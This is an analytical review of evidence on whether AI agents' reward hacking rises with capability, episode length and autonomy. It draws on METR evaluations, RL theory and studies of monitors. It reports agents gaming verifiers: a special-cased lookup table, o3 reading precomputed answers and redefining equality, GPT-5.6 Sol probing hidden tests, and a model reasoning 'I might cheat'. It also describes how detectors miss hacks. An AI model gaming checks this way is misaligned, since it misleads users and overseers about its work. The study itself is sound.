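# Whether reward hacking rates rise with model capability, episode length and agent autonomy

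## What reward hacking is and what a rising rate would mean

Reward hacking is getting a high score on a task by exploiting how the task is scored or set up instead of doing the intended work. The term comes from reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by making behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. In a well-known early case, an AI playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled, hitting targets for points, and never finished the race. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, a 2025 post by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, contrasts that program, which could not know what its designers wanted, with current language models, which can often describe the intended behaviour and still take the shortcut.

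Most of the concern today is about AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps, running commands and editing files. Do agents hack more as they become more capable, as they work for longer, and as fewer people check what they do? The answer depends a good deal on what counts as a hack and what the rate is measured over.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) defines reward hacking, which it calls "specification gaming", as an action that the model's developers or users did not intend and that scores highly under the evaluation function. An honest attempt that fails is not reward hacking, because it scores low. The definition does not refer to what the model knows, so an action can count as reward hacking without any sign that the model recognised it as a shortcut.

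### From task to score

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to repair the function `to_minutes`, which converts written durations to minutes. It handles "45m" correctly but gives wrong answers for any duration that includes hours. The project folder contains three tests that the agent can read: "45m" should give 45, "2h" should give 120 and "1h30m" should give 90. When the agent finishes, a grading script will run these tests and award 1 point if all three pass and 0 otherwise.

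The agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that gives the model its tools, files, network access and instructions. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. Each exchange of this kind is a step. The whole sequence, from the instructions to the final submission, is an episode or run. Here the agent opens the function, runs the tests, sees two of them fail and reads the test file. At this point it could write code that splits the text into hours and minutes. Instead it writes this:

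```python
def to_minutes(text):
    if text == "45m": return 45
    if text == "2h": return 120
    if text == "1h30m": return 90
    return 0
```

All three tests pass, the agent reports that the function works, and the script awards the point. The script is the verifier, the part of the setup that decides the score. In other tasks the verifier might be a large test suite or a second model acting as judge. The user then runs held-out tests, which the agent never sees. The function should return 180 for "3h" and 135 for "2h15m", but it returns 0 for both.

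A real repair would have earned the same point, so the score alone cannot distinguish the repair from the hack. To tell the two apart, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues took problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming puzzles, and had a language model alter one test in each so that its listed answer was subtly wrong. A correct program fails that test, so any submission that passes every test counts as a hack.

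Special-casing is a fairly mild exploit. METR caught o3, an OpenAI model, tampering with the verifier itself. One task called for a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring code would time the program and compare its output with a known correct answer. o3's program searched the running process for the answer that the scoring code had already computed, returned it, and disabled the synchronisation that the timing relied on. Another of its programs redefined equality so that every comparison with the correct answer returned true.

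Other cases are less clear. In one programming-contest task, agents often wrote code to read the answers from the task files, although the files didn't contain them. METR counted this as reward hacking. It excluded a different task, in which models used operations that the instructions forbade, because the models might have forgotten the rule. Both decisions seem reasonable, but deciding either one differently would change the reported rate.

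### During training and after it

RL makes whatever the model did in high-scoring episodes more likely. It would reinforce the lookup table's three `if` lines in the same way as a repair, because both earn the point. Over thousands of episodes, the model can learn to routinely use hacks that work.

A finished model no longer changes in this way, so a high score on an evaluation does not reinforce its behaviour. METR makes this point about its own tests, and treats hacking on them as evidence of something the model learned in training and carried over to similar tasks. For at least one model, the developer has confirmed such a link. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite Anthropic's account that Claude 3.7 Sonnet special-cased coding problems in deployment at least partly because its training had rewarded special-casing. Outsiders usually cannot trace the connection. Nishimura-Gasparian and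 colleagues had no access to the leading models' training environments, and could not determine how much of the hacking they saw came from exploits that training had reinforced and how much came from the general style of reasoning that RL produces.

A rising rate can mean that a model hacks more often on its training tasks as training goes on, or that newer finished models hack more often than older ones did. The first can happen without the second. A developer who sees hacking increase during training can patch the loophole and continue, so the finished model may not hack much.

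### Capability, length, horizon and autonomy

Capability is how well a model does tasks by honest means, for example the share of held-out tests that its code passes. Propensity is how often a model takes an exploit that it has noticed and could carry out. A weak model may have a low exploit rate only because it never gets far enough to hack. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues encountered this problem in a data-entry task, where models without RL reasoning training struggled to make the progress that the exploit required. Partly for this reason, they favoured exploits that take little skill, and they acknowledge that this may miss the more complex hacks of stronger models.

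Episode length is the number of steps an agent takes in one run. Task horizon is the size of the task, measured by the time a skilled human would need or by a stand-in such as lines of code. An episode can be shorter or longer than the task horizon suggests. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions, often writing the code in one go and looking up less. A thousand one-hour maths problems in a row would make a very long episode, but METR would treat them as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

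Autonomy is how far an agent acts without human approval. It covers the agent's permissions, how long it runs unattended, and how often it reaches a checkpoint, where a human reviews or approves the work before it continues. A long task can involve little autonomy. For example, moving a company's billing system to a new database might take an engineer two months, but if an engineer approves every change an agent makes, the agent never runs unattended for more than a few minutes. An agent that deletes old log files every night, with full access to the servers and no one watching, has far more autonomy, even though an engineer could do that job in ten minutes.

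Verifier quality is how reliably passing the verifier means the intended work was done, and how hard the verifier is to exploit. The three visible tests for `to_minutes` do badly on both counts. Verifier quality is the main difficulty in comparing rates, because it tends to change along with everything else (a two-month migration is much harder to check than a small bug fix). METR found that o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a suite of mostly software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. METR suggests that o3 may have hacked more on RE-Bench because it could read the entire scoring function there, but the RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and the harness was different. We can't tell from the two rates alone how much each of these contributed to the gap.

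### A rate of what, and found how?

The exploit rate is the share of runs with detected reward hacking. Runs are the usual unit, but there are others, and the choice of unit can determine whether the rate appears to rise.

Suppose a hypothetical agent hacks once per 1,000 steps on average, regardless of the task and of how far into the episode it is. In 1,000 runs of 20 steps each, it hacks about 20 times, so roughly 2% of runs contain a hack. In 1,000 runs of 200 steps each, it hacks about 200 times. Some of those runs contain more than one hack, so about 181 runs, or 18%, contain at least one. The rate per run is nine times higher, even though the agent is no more inclined to hack at any given step.

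Suppose also that each step takes 30 seconds, that 900 of the short runs and 400 of the long runs pass the verifier, and that every run with a hack passes.

| Unit | 20-step runs | 200-step runs |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks per 1,000 steps | 1 | 1 |
| Hacks per hour of agent work | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Share of all runs with a hack | 2% | 18% |
| Share of passing runs with a hack | 2.2% | 45% |

The bottom row increases the most because honest successes are rarer on the long tasks and hacks are more common. This row should also concern a customer who receives only work that passed. A researcher who wants to know whether long episodes change a model's behaviour needs the top row, ideally broken down by position in the episode.

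Sometimes we can't tell whether any single run is a reward hack. In one test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a customer-service model has to share a link that customers can use to rate it. One missing link could be an oversight, so the exploit rate is how often the model leaves out the link with belligerent customers minus how often it does so with friendly ones.

The measured rate also depends on how hacks are detected. METR picked out suspicious runs for human review in two ways, by looking for implausibly high scores and by having another model read the transcripts. When it applied both methods to the same set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), an Anthropic model, they found five hacks in total. Both methods caught two of these, the transcript reader alone caught another two, and the score check alone caught one. Nobody knows how many hacks both methods missed. The sample is tiny,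 but METR concluded that its counts might be serious underestimates. Score checks are especially likely to miss hacks that fail. When METR's staff read every o3 run in three groups of tasks, they found far more attempted hacks than the high scores had suggested.

Detectors probably miss a larger share of hacks in some models than in others, which makes measured rates hard to compare. METR expects hacks by more capable models to be harder to tell apart from legitimate work, so the measured rate could stay flat while the true rate rises. A better detector could also raise the measured rate when the true rate hasn't changed.

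### The 50% time horizon

The best-known measure of agent capability, METR's 50% time horizon, is given in minutes and hours, so it is easy to mistake for a measure of episode length. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. It then runs an agent six times on each task and fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that gives the agent's chance of success as a function of the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

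*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which proposed the time horizon measure, put o3 at around 110 minutes. In January 2026 METR estimated 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 (confidence interval 170 to 729). METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes further rapid improvement in public models. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take humans far longer than those in the original suite. A horizon of ten hours would mean that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks in the suite that take a skilled person ten hours. It would not mean that the model ran for ten hours or was left alone for that long.

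The new tasks were overdue because METR's previous suite, released in January 2026, had few long ones. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a human eight hours or more, and the human times for 26 of those were estimates. METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours on that suite were unreliable. It also checks runs for reward hacking and re-scores them where necessary, because counting hacks as successes would lengthen the measured time horizon.

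A time horizon applies to a particular kind of task. METR (2026) notes that the tasks in its suite are all self-contained, whereas most human projects that last months require collaboration. The November report added more open-ended work, and models did worse on it. According to Newsroom America, models were asked to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the results useful. One developer's internal figures are also more modest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October, working unaided, agents completed 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a human two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours.

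### Three claims to test

The capability claim is that, on the same tasks with the same verifier and harness, models that do better by honest means also hack in a larger share of runs. A flat or falling exploit rate as honest success rises would be evidence against it, provided all the models can carry out the exploits. Very different rates among equally capable models with different training would also weaken the claim, since that would suggest that training explains the difference. The verifier has to stay the same because a gap like the one between HCAST and RE-Bench could easily hide any difference between models.

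The claim that hacking rises with episode length has a weak and a strong version. The weak version is that longer episodes are more likely to contain a hack somewhere. It would count against this if the same model's exploit rate per run stayed level as episodes went from 20 steps to 200. The strong version is that something about a long episode makes the model more prone to hack, so the chance of a hack at each step rises as the episode goes on. The invented agent above fits only the weak version. Real comparisons are harder to interpret because longer episodes usually come with harder tasks. A model that runs out of honest options at step 150 and hacks might have hacked at step 5 if the task had been equally hopeless from the start.

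The autonomy claim is that the same model on the same task hacks more when it has wider permissions, runs unattended for longer or passes fewer checkpoints. A test of this claim must vary the oversight while keeping the task the same. If an agent that stops for approval every ten steps attempts just as many hacks as one that nobody reviews, the claim is wrong. The test must count attempts because a reviewer who rejects the `to_minutes` lookup table keeps it out of the finished code without making the agent less likely to write it.

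## Why rates might rise or fall in theory

There is no agreed theory of when and why models hack, a gap that *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) tries to fill with hypotheses from criminology. Simple arithmetic already helps, though. Before a run can contain a hack, there has to be an exploit in the task or its verifier. The model has to find the exploit and be able to carry it out. And it has to take the exploit instead of doing the work. Call the chances of these opportunity, exploit skill and propensity. The exploit rate is their product:

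exploit rate = opportunity × exploit skill × propensity

Exploit skill here is a chance among runs that contain an exploit. The examples below assume a detector that catches every hack.

Suppose half of all tasks contain an exploit. When there is one, a weak model finds it and can use it 20% of the time, and then chooses to use it half the time, so its hacking rate is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 5%. A stronger model finds the exploit and can use it 80% of the time, but then chooses to use it only 12.5% of the time, so its rate is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.125 = 5%. The rates match because the stronger model is four times as likely to find an exploit it can use but a quarter as likely to then use it, so comparing the rates alone would wrongly suggest that capability makes no difference. If the stronger model were as willing to use exploits as the weak one, it would hack in 20% of runs.

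A model that is better at predicting what a verifier will accept does not always hack more often. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) measured prediction skill and hack rate separately. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest prediction score in the comparison, 0.82, but its hack rate of 48% was lower than those of the other instruction-tuned models. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a much smaller model, scored 0.10 and hacked 8% of the time, probably because it never learned what the verifier would accept.

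An undated post, *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*, predicts that the rate of difficult hacks will jump once models become able to carry them out, but leaves open how further capability gains will affect the rate. That effect is hard to predict because once the exploit skill term in the product is close to 1, only opportunity and propensity can change the rate.

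An agent's opportunity to hack its reward depends on both the task and what the harness lets it access, such as whether it can edit the test files. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that as agents get wider access, the number of things to check tends to grow faster than the checking. In their economic model, each tool adds something to check, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair interacts, 5 tools give 15 things to check and 20 tools give 210. A team that writes two checks per tool would cover 67% of them with 5 tools and 19% with 20.

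Wang and Huang's argument depends heavily on how they count what each test covers. Any of dozens of interactions in a finished program can make a single held-out test fail, so a few good tests may cover more than their model assumes. They anticipate this objection and reply that a single score still leaves most dimensions of quality uncontrolled. Their proof is also about agents putting too little effort into whatever the score leaves out, which is milder than tampering with a verifier.

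### How a small chance adds up

Suppose an agent has the same chance *h* of hacking at every step. It gets through one step without hacking with probability 1 − *h*. If the steps are independent, it gets through *n* of them with probability (1 − *h*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance of at least one hack is what remains:

P(at least one hack in *n* steps) = 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*

With *h* = 0.5%, this gives 4.9% for 10 steps, 39.4% for 100 and 63.3% for 200. The rate grows almost in proportion to episode length at first, then flattens.

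Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same mathematics to agents failing their tasks. A model with a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve did. Ord has since concluded instead that failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on", in a piece quoted by Zhao (2026) in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Zhao argues that curves of success rate against task length cannot show such a decline, because tasks differ from one another.

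The same problem arises for hacking. Compare a set of tasks that all carry a 0.5% chance per step with a mixed set, in which half the tasks carry a 1% chance and the other half contain no exploit at all:

| Steps | All tasks at 0.5% | Half at 1%, half at zero |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 39.4% | 31.7% |
| 200 | 63.3% | 43.3% |

In the mixed set, hacking seems to slow down as episodes lengthen, although the chance of a hack at each step is constant within each task. The hacking rate also can't exceed 50%, because only half the tasks offer an opportunity to hack. Running each task several times would show that the set is mixed, since all the hacks would occur in the same half of the tasks.

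Zhao develops a version of this test for task failure and applies it to METR's data. Under assumptions that can't be verified from the data, the results for five leading models in an older release of the data are evidence against the chance of failure falling. The results from a newer release depend on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao recommends observing the same task at several lengths, which seems right for hacking too.

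The formula also assumes that steps are independent, so that earlier events in a run don't change the chance of a hack at the next step. This is doubtful for real agents. An agent repairing `to_minutes` that has already written code to split "1h30m" into hours and minutes has little left to gain from a lookup table. If most agents commit to honest work early, later steps add hardly any risk. An agent that gets stuck may instead become more likely to hack with each failure. Feedback could raise or lower the chance of a hack, since an error message may reveal how the verifier works, while a blocked exploit may discourage the agent from trying another.

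Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues (2026) provide some direct evidence on getting stuck. In *Breaking Bad*, they looked for a "going badly" signal in models' internal activity. They had each model write stories about everyday tasks going well or badly, none of which involved hacking, and took the average difference in activity between the two kinds of story. They then tracked this signal on coding tasks whose tests contradict the specification, so any pass is a hack. In Qwen3.6-27B, the signal rose over the ten turns before a hack and hardly moved in runs without one. Suppressing it moderately on one task cut the share of runs with a hack from 97% to 39%. The model still identified the tests as impossible but kept trying legitimate fixes for longer.

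For this model, the chance of hacking at each step seems to depend on what happened earlier in the run. But there was no signal level beyond which a run always hacked. In 73% of the runs without a hack, the signal at some point reached the level at which other runs hacked. The pattern also did not hold in GPT-OSS-20B, where the signal did not separate runs that hacked from runs that failed without hacking.

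Longer episodes give an agent more chances to get stuck. In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), success fell by a roughly constant proportion with each added step in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The other eight showed a threshold or cliff pattern, in which strong models stayed near perfect up to some critical length and then fell sharply. If hacking rises with failure, the exploit rate should climb smoothly with episode length in the 28 combinations and jump at the critical length in the other eight.

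### When an exploit is worth taking

Failure matters because it can make an honest solution look less likely to succeed, which makes an exploit more attractive by comparison. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues quote a transcript in which GPT-OSS-20B, after 23 failed attempts at a programming problem, reasoned, "Since I'm required to create solution, but I can't, I might cheat". The harness contained a function that returned the answer, and the model was not supposed to use that function.

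Suppose passing the verifier is worth 1 point. Honest work succeeds with probability *p* and costs effort *c*, measured in the same points. The exploit succeeds with probability *q* and costs effort *k*. There is also a reluctance *r*, which covers everything else that counts against the exploit, such as training, explicit instructions and the prospect of getting caught. The exploit is the better option when

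*q* − *k* − *r* > *p* − *c*

Take a simple exploit that any model can manage, with *q* = 0.95, *k* = 0.02 and *r* = 0.30. It is worth 0.63. The remaining numbers are invented too:

| | Honest success (*p*) | Honest cost (*c*) | Honest value (*p* − *c*) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, simple task | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | Exploit |
| Strong model, simple task | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 | Honest work |
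| Strong model, hard task | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | Exploit |

A strong model doesn't need an exploit to succeed at a simple task, but it does at a hard one. Hacking could therefore fall from one model generation to the next on a fixed benchmark, while customers who give each new model harder work see no improvement. Some evidence supports both parts of this argument. In *SpecBench* (2026), stronger models had smaller gaps between their scores on visible and held-out tests. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), two Claude models that never hacked on standard tasks did so in 1% to 2% of cases on harder variants with the same exploits available.

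The comparison can be useful even if a model doesn't carry out this calculation. Wang and Huang require only that an agent behave as if it were maximising something of this kind, and training that rewards scores would push behaviour in that direction.

For simplicity, the table assumes that both models can use the same exploit, but a weak model could not have managed o3's hack of the graphics-chip task. For exploits like that, both *p* and *q* rise with capability, so the stronger model may hack more even on a task it could do honestly. Capability may also make a model more or less reluctant to hack, because a more capable model may better understand what the user wants but may also be better at predicting what a reviewer will miss.

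Wang and Huang conjecture that, beyond some level of capability, an agent would gain more by making its work harder to assess than by improving it, because honest effort brings diminishing returns. They acknowledge that their argument for this is only partial.

### What reinforcement learning adds

In a common form of RL for language models, the model attempts each task several times, and training compares each attempt's score with the average for that task. Training makes attempts that score above the average more likely, and reinforces them more strongly the higher they score.

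This can strongly reinforce rare exploits, especially on tasks where honest attempts rarely succeed. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a hard task, and the only one that passes is a hack. If passing scores 1 and failing scores 0, the hack's score is 3.9 standard deviations above the average. If eight honest attempts had also passed, the hack's score would be only 0.9 standard deviations above the average, and each honest success would be reinforced just as much.

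Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, observed such dynamics in 325 training runs with small models on coding tasks that had known loopholes. They define the onset of hacking as the first training step at which at least half the attempts are hacks. Onset came earlier when easy tasks were put first than with many other orderings. They suggest this happens because hard tasks are then concentrated late in training, where few correct solutions compete with the hacks.

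More attempts per task could also make the onset earlier, because they raise the chance that at least one attempt contains the exploit, which training can then amplify. The accumulation formula applies here with attempts in place of steps. If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of containing the exploit, the chance of producing it at least once is 7.7% with 16 attempts and 27.4% with 64. A model that hacked more at the start did not necessarily reach the onset sooner, so the starting rate is a poor guide to where training will end up.

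Hacking attempts can also fall and then rise again during RL training. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), two small models first tried to rewrite the tests, but their rewrites didn't earn the reward, and they turned to solving the problems. Later they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing them with print statements that always passed. A researcher who stopped the experiment in the middle phase would have reported that RL reduces hacking.

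RL may make models more skilled at exploits through practice, and more inclined to use them because they earn reward. It may also teach general habits, such as persistence and a readiness to try long shots, that make hacking more likely on unfamiliar tasks. The post on sophisticated hacks raises this possibility and the question of whether it would happen even with flawless verifiers, which remains unclear. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites suggestive exploit rates of 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% for a sibling with RL training. But RL reinforces whatever scores well, so it should reduce hacking if the exploits stop working. Penalising the hacks that a monitor catches is riskier than making exploits fail because, as Deng and colleagues point out, the model may learn to hide them.

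### Three results from 2022

Much of this thinking predates language-model agents. It distinguishes a proxy reward, which is the score, from a true reward, which is what the designer wants. The question is how the two diverge as training improves a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it and the true reward rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Its example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which the owner values equally. If the score counts the attic and the bedroom, a higher score never comes with a less valuable result. If it counts only the attic, the robot scores more by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms.

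"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" proves that almost every proxy reward can be hacked if all policies are allowed, including those that act partly at random. The exceptions are a proxy that ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, and the trivial case in which one of the two rewards is constant. If only a finite set of policies is allowed, less trivial unhackable proxies always exist.

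This makes an opportunity to hack look close to certain for any realistic verifier, but only in the sense that a bad pair of policies exists, however unlikely training is to reach it. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking".

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. Under this definition, a proxy that tracks the true reward under some ordinary policy is hackable only if optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than under that policy. A coding model that special-cases a few functions but writes much better code overall than it did before training has therefore not hacked its reward, although every one of those functions would still count towards an exploit rate per run.

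Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested whether more capable agents score lower on the true reward. They trained agents on nine flawed proxy rewards in four settings: traffic control, pandemic policy, blood-sugar management and an Atari game. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network. For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as agents grew more capable, and in four of those cases it fell suddenly.

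In one of the traffic tasks, the designer wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Agents with small networks merged their car onto the highway, slightly slowing the traffic. Agents with larger networks parked it on the ramp, which kept the average speed up but left the passengers stuck.

In the Atari game, by contrast, larger networks scored higher on both the proxy and the true reward. Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive while shooting as little as possible, and took the game's own score as the true reward. The larger networks flew better and survived longer, although some agents found a bug that froze the plane in place.

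These agents had learned only to raise the proxy, so their propensity was in effect 1. The results are therefore good evidence that exploit skill can rise suddenly with capability, but they provide little evidence about a language model that can recognise a shortcut and decline it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied a verifier that is itself a model. Developers often train language models against a reward model, which predicts human preferences. Gao and colleagues let one large reward model stand in for human judgement, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised language models against the imitations. The true score, from the large model, rose at first and then fell. For RL they fitted it with

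*R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved the model's outputs from where they started. The constant α determines the early gains and β the later damage. Larger imitations had a smaller β, so a better verifier could withstand more optimisation.

The size of the optimised model made little difference. With 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, the true score peaked after almost the same amount of movement, and the gap between the imitation's score and the true score was almost the same. This is evidence against the idea that larger models automatically exploit a verifier more, though it comes from only two sizes. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model strategically, and that the pattern may not hold for models that can.

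*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the law also fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extended the law to include the amount of preference data. In its account, the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the smaller of log *M* and *K*, where *M* is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and *K* is the KL divergence that the training allows. Doubling the useful amount of optimisation then requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for instance from a thousand to a million. If this holds more widely, a verifier has to improve very quickly to keep up with the training against it.

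### Where the predictions differ

On fixed tasks with a fixed verifier, Pan and colleagues' results suggest that stronger models will hack more, perhaps with a sudden jump. Comparing the effort of hacking with the effort of doing the task suggests that they will hack less, because they can do the work. Both could be true of different exploits. Models could stop using easy exploits as they become able to use difficult ones, so an average over all exploits could hide two opposite trends. Comparisons between commercial models are unlikely to settle this. *EvalSafetyGap* does not infer any general effect of scale from them, because the models also differ in training, prompting and architecture.

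If models hack because they need to, a model that has stopped should start again when the task gets harder to do honestly and nothing else changes, unless it has a strong enough reluctance to hack.

If the chance of a hack is the same at every step, the hacking rate should follow the curve from 4.9% to 63.3% as episodes get longer, with hacks spread evenly over the steps. If models commit early, most hacks should come near the start, so lengthening an episode should add few. If models hack because they get stuck, hacks should follow repeated failures, whatever the step number. A 200-step episode of easy work would then contain very few hacks, and a 20-step episode on an impossible task could contain many.

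On autonomy, if a model weighs reward hacking against doing the task as intended, a checkpoint should reduce hacking attempts only if the model expects the review and takes it into account. Wang and Huang predict that giving the same model more tools will worsen the parts of its work that nobody scores.

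## What independent evaluators have reported

In 2025, METR began to see impossibly high scores while measuring how well models do software and AI research tasks. It had tried the tasks on people and AI agents beforehand, partly to make cheating hard, but OpenAI's o3 still found ways to do it. In June 2025, METR wrote that o3 seemed to hack substantially more often than earlier models, but it called this an impression because it hadn't measured the overall frequency across models.

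### o3 in two sets of tasks

METR reported that o3 hacked in 0.7% of runs on HCAST and over 43 times as often on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of about 30% on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, it hacked in every run. These numbers come from an earlier version of o3, though METR saw similar results with the released one.

METR suggests that seeing the scoring code on RE-Bench may have raised o3's reward hacking rate. The code revealed weaknesses in the verifier, and reading it may also have prompted the model to consider exploiting them.

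METR also detected hacks differently on the two benchmarks. On RE-Bench, it looked for implausibly high scores. That wouldn't work on HCAST, where scores can't go above 1 and many tasks are pass or fail, so METR relied on a monitor, a model that reads the transcripts. If the monitor missed half the hacks on HCAST and staff found all of them on RE-Bench, the true rate on RE-Bench would still be about 22 times the rate on HCAST. The monitor would have had to miss about 98% of hacks for detection to explain the whole gap, which seems unlikely.

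### Telling o3 not to hack

METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

METR then tested how added instructions affected o3's hacking on a single task, Optimize LLM Foundry, which asks for a faster version of a script that trains a language model. It ran the original prompt and four versions with an added instruction 20 times each, and counted the runs in which o3's first response described a plan to hack. The rate was 80% with the original prompt and between 70% and 95% with the additions, which included requests to solve the task the intended way and not to cheat. When METR presented the task as helping scientists do research with real-world consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 attempts. METR thought o3 could probably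 tell the scenario was contrived.

Twenty runs per prompt are too few to show which instruction worked best, since a result of 16 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. But none of the instructions came close to stopping the hacking, and that result doesn't depend on small differences. Counting plans also measures propensity better than counting successful hacks, because it includes plans the model would have failed to carry out. The main weakness is that the test used only one task, on which o3 already hacked most of the time.

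METR paid the people who tested its tasks more for better scores, so they had a reason to cheat, but it knows of only one who hacked in the way the models did. People do have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and METR has occasionally caught them doing so.

### How well the detectors work

METR's counts depend heavily on its monitors. In one test of these, a pilot with OpenAI, METR wrote a classifier to look for hacking in o3's private reasoning. OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries and returned the 15 most suspicious cases plus 10 chosen at random from the rest. METR's reviewers confirmed that the flagged cases contained reasoning about reward hacking, which is good evidence that the classifier's top picks were right. But ten random cases are too few to show how much it missed. Even if all ten were clean, up to a quarter of the remaining queries could plausibly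 have contained hacking.

The larger test uses MALT, a dataset of 10,919 agent runs by 21 models on 403 tasks. METR built it because it had no labelled runs to test its monitors on. MALT includes 103 runs in which a model hacked without being prompted to, and 1,014 that reviewers confirmed as benign. The best monitor had an AUROC of 0.96, meaning that, given one hack and one benign run, it would rate the hack as more suspicious 96% of the time. When METR set the monitors to raise false alarms on 5% of benign runs, the best ones caught 80% to 90% of the runs with the behaviour they were looking for.

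A 5% false-alarm rate can badly distort a comparison between suites if nobody reviews the flags. Suppose 1% of runs in one suite and 30% in another contain hacks, and a monitor catches 85% of the hacks in both. It would flag 5.8% of runs in the first suite, mostly false alarms, and 29% in the second. The second suite's hacking rate would appear to be five times the first's, when it is actually 30 times. METR's practice of reviewing flagged runs matters because human review removes the false alarms, but it can't recover hacks that the monitor never flagged.

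MALT probably understates how many reward hacks monitors miss. METR found its 103 examples through odd scores, automated classification and searches for words such as "exploit". Hacks that left none of these traces are missing from the test, and monitors may do worse on them. The dataset also contains 8,229 runs that METR presumed benign without a full review. METR estimates that 6% of these labels are wrong, or about 490 runs. Some of those runs will involve other problems, such as giving up early, but the total is still several times the number of known hacks.

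METR chose many of the runs in its MALT dataset because they looked suspicious, so it warns against using the frequency of labels to estimate how common each behaviour is. The dataset therefore can't show whether the newer of its 21 models hacked more than the older ones.

### GPT-5.6 Sol and its three time horizons

A year after the o3 report, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated on its ReAct harness, in which the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

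METR's summary gives the model's rank but not its cheating rate, so we can't tell how large the increase was. The time horizon estimate depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts. METR normally counts them as failures, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding those runs gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

The estimates differ so much because a few long tasks can greatly shift the point where the fitted curve crosses 50%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only five of the suite's 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or more.

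Take an invented model that succeeds honestly on 95% of one-hour tasks. In 100 runs on 16-hour tasks, it succeeds honestly in 40, hacks in 40 and fails in 20. Drawing METR's kind of curve through these two points gives the time horizons in the third column:

| Hacks count as | Success on invented 16-hour tasks | Invented model's time horizon | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
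| Failures | 40 of 100 | 11 hours | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (runs dropped) | 40 of 60 | 38 hours | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | 80 of 100 | 189 hours | Over 270 hours | Not given |

In the last two rows, the invented model still succeeds more than half the time on its longest tasks. The curve therefore crosses 50% beyond the data, and a small change in its slope moves the crossing point by days.

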